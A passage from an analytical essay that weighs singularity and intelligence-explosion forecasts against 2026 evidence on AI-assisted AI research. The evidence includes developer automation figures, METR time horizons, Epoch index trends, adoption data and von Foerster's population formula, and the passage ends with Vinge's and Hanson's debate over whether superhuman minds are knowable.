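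Nobody has measured any of the later figures. Kokotajlo and Lifland drew on a survey of AI researchers and on their own reasoning, and in December 2025 they added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuition. Their 80 per cent range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, which is wide enough to include both what Vinge feared and Max More's surge. The scenario gives a single date, December 2027, which doesn't show this uncertainty. At the end of 2025 the group replaced the forecast with a revised model of both timelines and takeoff, which Ord cites as the AI Futures Model (2026).

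### Which singularity claims the models include

The models give some of the older claims an exact form and omit others altogether.

| Claim | What corresponds to it in the models |
|---|---|
| Technology improves at a steady exponential rate (Kurzweil's recent description) | p equal to 1 |
| The growth rate itself rises exponentially (Kurzweil in 2001) | Growth proportional to A log A |
| Smarter machines set off an intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | p above 1, or equally r above 1, if A stands for intelligence |
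| Progress reaches infinity at a finite date (Solomonoff's and Moravec's equations) | p above 1 in a continuous model, and a generation time that shrinks towards zero fast enough |
| Takeoff lasts hours (Vinge's hard takeoff) | A very short generation time with large gains in each round |
| Experiments and institutions hold progress back (More, Chollet) | σ below 1, or a minimum generation time |
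| One project outruns the rest of the world (Yudkowsky) | How far improvements spread between developers, in models with more than one |
| The economy moves to a much faster growth mode (Hanson) | The economic loop, together with automation outside software |
| Minds of a better kind appear (Vinge's strong superhumanity) | Nothing, if A stands for efficiency |
| People merge with machines (Kurzweil) | Nothing |
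| Humans cannot predict or understand what follows (Vinge's unknowability claim) | Nothing |

The modellers extend their curves past the point beyond which Vinge thought we could not see, and Kokotajlo and Lifland even give a month for the arrival of minds far beyond ours. Vinge could still be right, because someone who knew that A would be a million in 2030 would still not know what such minds would want or do. But to extend λ and β past the human level, a modeller has to assume that duplicated work and harder ideas will slow superhuman research in much the same way as they slow ours. If Vinge was right that we can't understand what better minds will do, we have little reason to trust that assumption.

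## Does AI research now speed itself up?

AI companies now use their own systems to help build the next ones, so the feedback that Good imagined exists in some form. But feedback doesn't guarantee acceleration, as the chip industry's growing need for researchers showed.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps getting faster even if the number of human researchers and the supply of compute stay the same. The condition matters because AI companies have been adding both. If a company triples its compute every year and its models improve faster, the extra compute may be the whole reason.

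*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a stricter test. An AI system must help build a successor that can make the next advance of similar size with less effort, or a bigger advance with the same resources. Each successor must then do the same. Progress can speed up in calendar time without passing this test. For example, a company might run so many agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that their numbers outweigh the rising difficulty of further advances.

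### Three links in the loop

Cunningham and his co-authors, nine economists including two at METR, divide the loop into three links. AI systems add to research effort, research effort improves algorithms, and better algorithms make AI systems more capable. The strength of a link is the percentage by which one quantity rises when the previous one rises by 1 per cent. The strength of the whole loop is the product of the three strengths. If the product is above 1, the loop sustains itself, which corresponds to a feedback exponent p above 1.

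"Capability" here means a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many tests of AI systems. "Efficiency" means how little compute it takes to train a model of a given capability.

| Link | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort to better algorithms | Doubling effort eventually doubles efficiency | Both have roughly tripled every year |
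| Better algorithms to capability | Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 index points | Scores of past models compared with their training compute |
| Capability to research effort | Unknown | Almost no direct evidence |

For the loop to sustain itself, the 4.5 points gained from doubling efficiency must double research effort, so each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, successive models from the AI company Anthropic, are one point apart.

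Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has recently corresponded to a productivity gain of about 9 per cent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found that AI made engineers more productive. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff estimated that they were about four times as productive as they would be without AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded, but meeting the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

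The 9 per cent is probably too high, because people may overestimate how much AI helps them. In a wider METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a doubling over 16 points would be only about 4 per cent a point.

The threshold is uncertain too. The paper assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but one estimate it lists is a tenfold annual gain. If that is right and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, which is below the estimate of 9 per cent. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort has grown much faster than the paper assumes, each unit of effort achieves less and the threshold rises again.

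The effect of each point may also have changed over the 16 points, which an average would not show. If the first eight points made no difference to productivity and the last eight brought the entire fourfold gain, each recent point would have raised productivity by about 19 per cent, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

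They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but appears to be strengthening. In a note for METR, two of them called the calibration very loose and a first draft. They listed several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fizzle out, but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They wrote that they "cannot rule out" an extended and rapid acceleration.

One experiment suggests that agents may use up the easy improvements quickly. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that human programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The programmers' labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. This was a single agent run on one task, so other areas of research might have more easy improvements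 left.

Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes a scenario in which a laboratory's researchers already make its compute go four times as far each year, and automation then multiplies the research workforce by ten. In the extreme case, the gains become ten times as large, but the essay considers this unlikely and suggests that they might only double, or rise by 20 per cent. These outcomes correspond to a λ of 1, about 0.3 and about 0.08 in Jones's equation.

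Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, the loop is more likely to speed up progress only in the abilities useful for AI research than in AI's abilities generally. They expect the fastest progress where a computer can check the result quickly, as in software and much of mathematics.

### Can extra researchers replace experiments?

Whitfill and Wu tried to find out how far careful thinking can replace experiments by looking at how much compute DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought per employee between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If the companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, that would suggest they could substitute compute and researchers for each other.

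In the first version of their analysis, they simply count compute and find an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 2.58. This means that a 1 per cent rise in pay relative to the price of compute went with 2.58 per cent more compute per employee. A value that far above 1 makes a software explosion possible.

In the second version, they count how many experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its best model. If research compute and the compute for the final model both grow tenfold, this number stays the same. Better algorithms don't raise it either, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiments and for the final model by the same factor. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

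The answers differ because the two versions measure different prices. A unit of compute got cheaper, but a full-size experiment got more expensive because models grew faster than prices fell. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute rather than staff. That growing share suggests that compute can replace staff if the price is falling, but that companies can't do without compute if the price is rising.

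The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff numbers include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also lacked yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, and final training runs only 10 per cent. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed, both versions' estimates could be wrong. The second version's estimate is especially likely to be affected, because a fixed ratio means that the number of full-size experiments never changed.

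The underlying dispute is whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons for both answers. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but a small experiment may reveal little about methods that help only at a large scale. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI systems doing research would be no better than people at such extrapolation. If these systems steadily got better at it, the bottleneck would ease.

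Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easy way to learn more. Companies could ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both doubled.

### What the developers report

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much of their own research AI does, including in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), but the figures measure different things.

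| Developer's claim | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude wrote over 80% of approved code in May 2026 | Code that people accepted into Anthropic's software | More code need not mean more progress |
| Anthropic: staff were about four times as productive in April 2026 | Employees' own estimates | People may misjudge their productivity |
| Anthropic: Claude "led" 26% of AI research and development in August 2026 | Work that Claude completed with only high-level human supervision | Anthropic's own models made the ratings |
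| OpenAI: agents worked 3.1 days for every human workday by mid-August 2026 | Time that agents spent working | An agent's day may achieve less than a person's |
| OpenAI: it had an "automated research intern" by September 2026 | Well-defined tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days | People set the tasks and often have to step in |

The most striking rise is in the share of work that Claude led. Anthropic put this share at under 1 per cent in February 2026, and Chan and colleagues give 1 per cent for March. But if agents did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would still go only about 1.35 times as fast. The actual gain could be larger, because AI also helps people with the remaining work. However, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review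 had become a bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code.

Anthropic didn't claim that AI had doubled its rate of progress. It estimated that doubling would require a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed, or roughly fortyfold if the fourfold figure is right. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and offers a guess that making researchers' labour about five times as fast would be enough to double overall progress. On that view, a true fourfold gain would nearly double progress, but the piece also expresses doubt that the gain is real.

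OpenAI's "intern" is also not yet an independent researcher. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, warns against taking the figure of 3.1 workdays to mean that each researcher had gained three colleagues. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), the company acknowledged that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

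Both companies chose what to publish and gain from appearing to be ahead. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the public evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases and is not enough to forecast automated AI research.

### What outside measures record

METR's time horizon offers a partial check on the companies' claims. It is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that an AI system completes half the time. METR hired programmers to establish these times, according to Understanding AI. GPT-2 could manage tasks that took a programmer about two seconds, and GPT-5 tasks that took around three hours. The horizon at first doubled about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three months, according to Chan and colleagues.

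METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it put Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, at "at least" 16 hours. The measure reached this limit just as the companies' figures began to jump, so we can't tell from the series whether the doubling time shrank further while Claude was taking over more of Anthropic's research.

The Epoch index has no such ceiling yet. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's horizon sped up by 40 per cent in October of that year. These changes fit an acceleration, but they came before agents did much research. Epoch notes that the changes roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or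 failure of its attempts. Human researchers could have introduced both of these methods without help from AI.

Since then the index has risen at a fairly steady rate. The record went from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch's earlier estimate of about 15. The writer Ramez Naam, in "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?" (September 2026), argues that progress has not kept accelerating.

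A steady rise on this index still reflects exponential growth in the inputs to the models. Cunningham and colleagues use figures in which training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these trends would add 16 to 18 points a year, which is enough to explain the recent rise without AI's help with research, although public data on training compute since 2024 are poor.

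In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd examines other signs of acceleration and also finds them inconclusive. Revenue at the leading AI companies seemed to be accelerating, but mainly because of Anthropic, whose growth might slow now that it has caught up with OpenAI. Compute prices might be rising, which would happen if better algorithms made chips more useful and demand grew faster than factories could meet it. Todd concludes that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

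### What AI researchers expect

Field and colleagues interviewed their 25 researchers before any of the 2026 figures appeared. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over research. They disagreed about what would happen next. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, who know more about the newest systems but also have a stake in their success.

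Twenty of the 25 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their most capable systems for internal use. If those seventeen are right, the start of an acceleration may not show up in the public series. One company scientist defended the word "singularity" and compared it to an event horizon, because he couldn't picture what such rapid self-improvement would lead to.

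By September 2026, some prominent researchers were publicly arguing that an intelligence explosion was possible. Deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper. They argue that AI may automate most AI research within a few years, and that software progress alone could then compress years of advances into months or less.

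By one estimate, a single developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 on a task that takes a researcher a day. That is enough to do the daily work of 20 million researchers, assuming that AI systems as good as experts would cost no more to run than present ones.

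They then use estimates of the returns ratio, r, from three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. They calculate that efficiency would first double in 4.5 months and that each later doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. After about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

This projection depends on full automation and the absence of other bottlenecks. The estimates of r are very uncertain, and the likely range extends below 1 in two of the three areas. The average value of λ behind the projection is 1.4, which implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Jones's model doesn't allow a λ above 1. The estimate may be this high because compute grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the progress attributed to researchers came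 from more computers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this could make r look too high.

They also write that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues' calculation for this, so it is not independent support for that work.

Some forecasters are more confident. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", a November 2026 update by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027.

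### Which pattern would support whom

Good, Hanson and Thorstad would lead us to expect different things as machines take over more of the research.

| View | Pattern that would support it | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Good: machines that design better machines cause an explosion | Yearly gains keep growing even after we allow for extra compute, and each new system needs less work to improve | Gains on the Epoch index have been roughly steady since the increase in 2024 |
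| Hanson: many small improvements spread through the economy, and cheap machine workers speed up growth | Developers advance together, and output accelerates as machines replace workers in many industries | Nine in ten executives in a survey of over 5,000 reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over three years |
| Thorstad: rising difficulty and bottlenecks prevent runaway growth | AI does more of the research, but yearly gains stay level or shrink | Agents' gains on NanoGPT levelled off, and the index held steady as Claude led more work |

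The record so far fits Thorstad's view best, but it would look much the same in the early stages of an intelligence explosion. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, feedback can become strong enough to amplify itself before any acceleration is visible. Ord's generation time explains part of the delay. A large training run can take three months or more, and developers need more time to prepare and test the model. Research that agents led in August 2026 may therefore not affect a released model until 2027.

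The best evidence would therefore come from models that companies develop after agents have taken over much of the work. If these models scored well above the existing trend without extra growth in compute, that would support Good's view, especially if the next generation repeated the gain. Continued steady progress would favour Thorstad's view, but only if companies were still trying to advance as fast as they could. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reports that Pachocki expects AI laboratories to slow down voluntarily for safety reasons. Progress could then level off even if the feedback had become strong enough to sustain an explosion.

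## Have the predicted signs and dates come true?

Vinge thought people in ordinary jobs would notice the singularity coming, and between 1993 and 2005 he named signs that it was approaching and signs that it would never arrive. AI could instead speed up AI research while changing little outside the companies that build it.

| Sign | What Vinge thought it would indicate | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
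| Lasting technological unemployment | A singularity | Not seen, though young workers in some jobs have lost ground |
| Ideas spread ever faster | A singularity | True of AI tools, hard to measure otherwise |
| Programmers train large systems instead of designing them | A singularity | Clearly true |
| The best research groups stop running short of skilled people | A singularity | Partly true, since AI agents do much of the work but people still direct them |
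| Computer hardware stops improving | No singularity | Depends on the measure |
| Software gains little from better hardware | No singularity | True of test scores, perhaps not of useful work |

### Jobs and ideas

Vinge wrote in 1993 that automation would take over increasingly high-level work, that a small and shrinking elite would do everything truly productive, and that lasting technological unemployment would finally arrive. In 1998 he added that job losses would not count as a sign of the singularity if the jobs merely moved to other industries.

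Employment data do not show this yet. In an August 2026 update to Stanford's "Canaries" study, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported no widespread displacement. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Some of these people may have found work elsewhere, which Vinge would not have counted. Employers also tend to cut junior hiring first when they are unsure about the economy, so AI may not be the only cause.

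There is some evidence for the shrinking elite. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written functions in the programming language Python and ran it on the work of about 160,000 developers. They estimate that AI writes 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* dates the figure to the end of 2024 and adds that the least experienced programmers use AI most, but that experienced ones get the productivity gains. If that holds in other professions, employers would have less reason to hire beginners, even when there is plenty of work.

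Vinge thought that radical ideas had once taken decades to enter the culture and now took about eighteen months, though he joked that he might just be losing his imagination with age. Roughly two years after ChatGPT launched, AI was writing more than a quarter of new American Python code, but people can adopt a useful tool without accepting any radical idea. Vinge's own idea spread much more slowly. He first published it in 1983, and several of the best-known AI researchers did not jointly argue that an intelligence explosion might be near until 2026.

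### Software that people train

In 1998 Vinge proposed watching how programmers build very large systems. He would bet against a singularity if they kept engineering every step, but thought one likely if they turned to non-deterministic methods that resembled biology. In that case, he said, people might describe the most powerful systems in animal terms within ten or fifteen years.

Vinge (2005) gave more detail in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, listing both neural networks and programming as a form of training or teaching. He also expected software to waste far more computing power than even the worst programmers of 2005 did, and thought the source of the waste would be hard to find.

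This was probably his best prediction. The leading AI systems are neural networks that developers train on enormous amounts of data. A system can answer the same question differently on different days, and developers often can't explain why it gave a particular answer. Even his timing was good, since neural networks began to win the main image-recognition contests in 2012.

The prediction matters because Vinge saw unmanageable complexity as the most likely obstacle to a singularity. Training avoids part of that complexity, because nobody has to write down how to recognise a face. But this is evidence only that programmers found a way past one obstacle, not of how fast they would progress afterwards.

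### Murphy's Counterpoint and the hardware curve

Murphy's Counterpoint is the rule that each doubling of hardware power adds the same amount to what software can do. Vinge lacked a measure of effectiveness, but the Epoch Capabilities Index can serve as one. Cunningham and his co-authors estimate that each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points to the index, so the rule is correct on this measure.

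Whether that prevents a runaway depends on how much each point raises researchers' productivity. At the same economists' estimate of 9 per cent a point, each doubling of compute would make researchers about 47 per cent more productive. Even at 4 per cent a point, the gain would be about 19 per cent per doubling. At either rate, steady doublings of compute would bring exponential gains in useful work, even though the scores rose in a straight line. Murphy's Counterpoint can therefore be true of test results but not of the work that Vinge cared about.

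The evidence from hardware is just as ambiguous. In 1993 Vinge wrote that if no singularity was coming, hardware performance might begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design of increasingly complex machines. Processor clock speeds did stop rising quickly in about 2005, but the number of transistors on the best chips kept growing.

In 2005 Vinge said that some hardware would probably keep improving even without a singularity, particularly large structures made of simple parts, such as memory. AI chips contain thousands of copies of fairly simple arithmetic circuits, so their progress fits the levelling-off scenario as well as it fits a singularity.

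In his 2005 talk, he also listed bloated software with diminishing benefits and a growing number of inventions that people could make but don't. Recent studies of programmers have found something similar.

### More code, but not more use

Max More's view is that people and institutions would slow superintelligence to their own pace. Software is a hard test of this view because publishing a program doesn't require building a factory. If institutions slow progress even in software, they probably slow it more elsewhere.

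*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared their output with records of their AI use. The study counted commits, or saved changes to a program.

| AI tools adopted so far | Cumulative rise in commits |
|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 40% |
| Interactive coding agents as well | 140% |
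| Autonomous coding agents as well | 180% |

Releases of finished software rose by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's September 2026 summary of the study. If both figures are right, more than twice as many commits now go into each release. Agents may commit work in smaller pieces than people do, which could explain part of the difference. But Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, with no increase in total use.

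They blame human bottlenecks such as the steps between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so AI is a poor replacement for the human part. In the kind of model Whitfill and Wu use, if the two start with equal weight and human effort stays fixed, unlimited AI labour could raise output by at most 26 per cent. That is close to the observed rise in releases, but the limit would be higher if machines also took over the human steps.

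Another analysis, *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026), attributes even less to AI. It reports that software packages that first appeared after ChatGPT had about 13 releases in their first year, compared with 6 for packages from 2014. But the figure had already reached 10 in 2019, before modern AI coding tools existed. The analysis suggests that automated testing and publishing tools may explain the rise equally well.

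Change is slower still across the whole economy. "Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future" (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) cites a US Census survey in which the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. At that rate, half of all firms would be using AI by about 2031. New technologies often spread faster in the middle of their rise, however, so it may happen sooner.

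McKinsey's "The state of AI in 2026" (August 2026) found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

More was therefore right about what companies get out of AI so far, but less right about how quickly people adopt it. Programmers changed how they work within a few years. The steps that have to follow haven't kept pace, and some of that delay isn't the fault of any institution. For example, people have only so many hours to use apps, however many there are.

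### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the modern case for slow change in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They call AI "normal" because they expect people to stay in control of it and its effects to take decades to spread. They put electricity and the internet in the same category, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish several steps that forecasts often treat as one: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and organisations then rearrange their work to benefit. Better methods can arrive quickly, but the later steps depend on how fast people and institutions change. Electric motors brought factories little benefit until owners rebuilt the factories around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes can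 kill, as in medicine, because hospitals and regulators want evidence of safety first.

The figures on releases and profits fit this account well. So far they are also evidence against Vinge's forecast of throw-away infrastructure, which he thought would force adoption within thirty years of 1998.

One reply is that an AI agent, unlike electricity, can help install itself by writing the software that connects it to a company's old systems and then training the staff. If so, the delay might shrink as AI agents improve. One way to test this is to see whether the gap between commits and releases starts to close.

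A more serious reply is that slow adoption doesn't protect anyone, because AI companies can use their systems for their own research before hospitals or banks adopt them. Capability could advance quickly inside a few laboratories while the Census figures rose by half a point a month, which is why Kokotajlo objected to using economic growth as a warning. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in part that AI systems need experience in real workplaces to learn things nobody has written down. This is plausible for medicine or management, but less so for AI research, because the systems can get that experience in the laboratory itself.

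### The population that should have become infinite

The most exact dated prediction came from the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who published a formula in *Science* in 1960 that has world population reaching infinity on 13 November 2026. The day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, but the year came from fitting a curve to 24 population estimates spanning two thousand years.

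The formula assumes that the population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, which is a feedback exponent of 2:

dN/dt = N²/C

N = C/(T − t)

Here N is the population, t is the date, T is the date of the singularity, and C is a constant of about 180 billion. The predicted population is therefore roughly 180 billion divided by the number of years left, and it doubles each time half the remaining time passes. The actual figures below come from Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

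| Year | Years left | Population from the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1800 | 227 | 0.8 billion | 1 billion |
| 1927 | 100 | 1.8 billion | 2 billion |
| 1974 | 53 | 3.4 billion | 4 billion |
| 1987 | 40 | 4.5 billion | 5 billion |
| 2022 | 5 | 37 billion | 8 billion |

The formula predicted world population well for three decades. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that it was more accurate than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and that growth began to fall behind it around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, found that population was still ahead of the formula's prediction in 1994, halfway to the predicted date.

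In Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the demographer Dalkhat Ediev says the curve may have captured a real feedback, in which more people produce more knowledge, which helps more people survive. But the growth came mainly from falling death rates, especially among children. Once most children survived, death rates could fall little further, and parents almost everywhere turned out to want about two children. The biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that growth peaked in the early 1960s, so von Foerster described the pattern correctly just as it was ending.

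The formula would have failed even if births had stayed high. Scott Alexander points out in a blog post, reprinted as Slate Star Codex Abridged's *1960*, that a population can at most double in each generation, even under perfect conditions. From 1977 onwards, the formula required a doubling in less than 25 years. This limit rules out a finite-time singularity in the same way as Ord's minimum generation time.

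A curve that fits past data well can also give the wrong date if the process later changes. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) fitted population from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found that von Foerster's kind of curve, with a singularity in 2030, describes only the years from 1700 to 2000. An earlier curve fits everything before 1700, but its singularity falls in 3130, 1,100 years later. Yakovenko attributes the switch between curves to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

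Yakovenko's own extrapolation already looks too low. He predicts a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, but Popular Science puts the population at around 8.3 billion now. The difference may be due to his use of World Bank figures, which run slightly lower than the United Nations'.

The economist Javier Birchenall extends the warning to AI, arguing that its present rate of progress may be real and important without leading to endless acceleration. He applies the same caution to population decline. If the world's population kept falling at Japan's rate of 0.77 per cent a year, the Earth would be empty on 5 May 3108.

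The analogy is limited because von Foerster's feedback stopped when people had fewer children, and the growth of AI doesn't depend on how many children people want. Alexander (2019) suggested that AI might restart the loop by turning money into researchers. Hanson and Solomonoff had built their forecasts on the same possibility. Von Foerster's failure shows why forecasters need to ask which input drives a curve and how long that input can keep growing. For AI, one such input is training compute, which companies can't multiply four- or fivefold every year forever.

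### The other dates

| Prediction | Date given | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | By the end of the twentieth century | Did not happen |
| Yudkowsky: "Singularity 2005" | 2005 | Did not happen |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence | Between 2005 and 2030 | Undecided |
| Kurzweil: a machine with human-level intelligence | 2029 | Undecided |
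| Kurzweil: the singularity | 2045 | Undecided |

This record contains fewer clear failures than it seems to. Good's forecast was only that the event was more likely than not, and a forecast like that can be reasonable even if it misses. Yudkowsky's date was a target rather than a forecast, and the other dates have not yet arrived.

In 1993, Vinge forecast that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023. He also wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, and about four years of that range remain. He gave the range because the writer Charles Platt had complained that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising such advances within thirty years.

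Platt's complaint is weaker because Kurzweil has not moved his dates back. In 2029, people could at least try to check whether a machine meets Kurzweil's definition of AGI. Vinge named no test for "greater than human", so if an AI system in 2030 outperforms the best scientists but can't run a household, his supporters and critics could both claim to have been right.

At the start of his 2005 talk, Vinge himself told programmers not to trust a trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", or any single grand prediction. He advised them to prepare several scenarios and watch for symptoms.

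### What forecasters expect now

Current forecasts range from next year to the middle of the century, partly because they are forecasts of different things.

| Source | What the date refers to | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first "general" AI system | October 2032 |
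| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April to May 2026 | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |

The AI Futures Project's date comes from the title of its update. In the group's 2025 forecast, the takeoff starts with a superhuman coder, which could exist long before a system that outperforms nearly every lawyer and accountant.

More than 1,700 people had made forecasts on each of the two questions on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. For the earlier date, a single system must pass several tests, including a conversation in which judges take it for a person, a school mathematics exam and a video game. The later date requires harder tests and a robot that can assemble a model car. The four-year gap therefore partly reflects how hard the forecasters think robotics is.

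"Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) set the most demanding standard. Its median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, five years after Kurzweil expects people to have merged with AGI. Superforecasters, who have unusually accurate prediction records, said 2047. The institute has warned that recent results on AI tests suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

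## Could people understand minds more capable than their own?

Even a correct date for the singularity would leave open whether anyone could make sense of what came after it. In his 1993 essay, Vinge described it as a point where people have to discard their old models, and elsewhere he called what lies beyond it unknowable. "Unknowable" can mean at least four things:

1. People can't predict what more capable minds will do.
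2. People can't understand such minds even in principle, however patiently someone explains.
3. People could understand them eventually, but not in the time available.
4. People can't check whether the minds' work is correct.

People can understand, predict or check something without being able to do the other two. Meteorologists understand how the atmosphere works but can't predict a particular storm a month ahead. Babylonian astronomers predicted lunar eclipses from repeating cycles without knowing what caused them. Anyone can check that a new key opens a lock without knowing how the locksmith cut it.

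### The goldfish

Vinge compared people trying to understand posthumans with goldfish trying to understand people. In the September 1998 posts by Finney and colleagues, he wrote that the coming change would be roughly as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and added "(or a goldfish :-)". He contrasted it with earlier changes in technology, which the human mind was flexible enough to accommodate.

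The comparison is strongest when we contrast the goldfish with a person from the past. A telephone would bewilder a clerk from 1800, but a patient teacher could explain radio to him within months, because he already has language, numbers and the idea of a cause. No amount of teaching could give a goldfish the idea of a plan, even though human plans affect it every day, such as when someone feeds it or changes its bowl. If strongly superhuman minds had a faculty that we lack entirely, we would be in the goldfish's position. Our record of learning new things wouldn't count against this, because everything we have learned so far was within reach of the faculties we have.

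Robin Hanson replied that goldfish can't understand people because they can't think abstractly at all, not because people are so far above them. He thought the crucial step in evolution was general language. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a huge range of claims, and restricted ones. He argued that a general mind's understanding of another mind depends mostly on how much it knows about minds, and that others can tell it about kinds it has never met. People had already learned a lot about quantum computers, for example, after only a few years of serious thought.

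Hanson (1998), in *Incomprehensible Minds*, also argued that the sciences of mind already let us imagine a "zoo of possible minds", each with its own strengths and weaknesses. He said that for Vinge to be right, the world would have to start producing creatures outside this zoo before it had produced many of those inside it, and the creatures we can't imagine would have to be the important ones.

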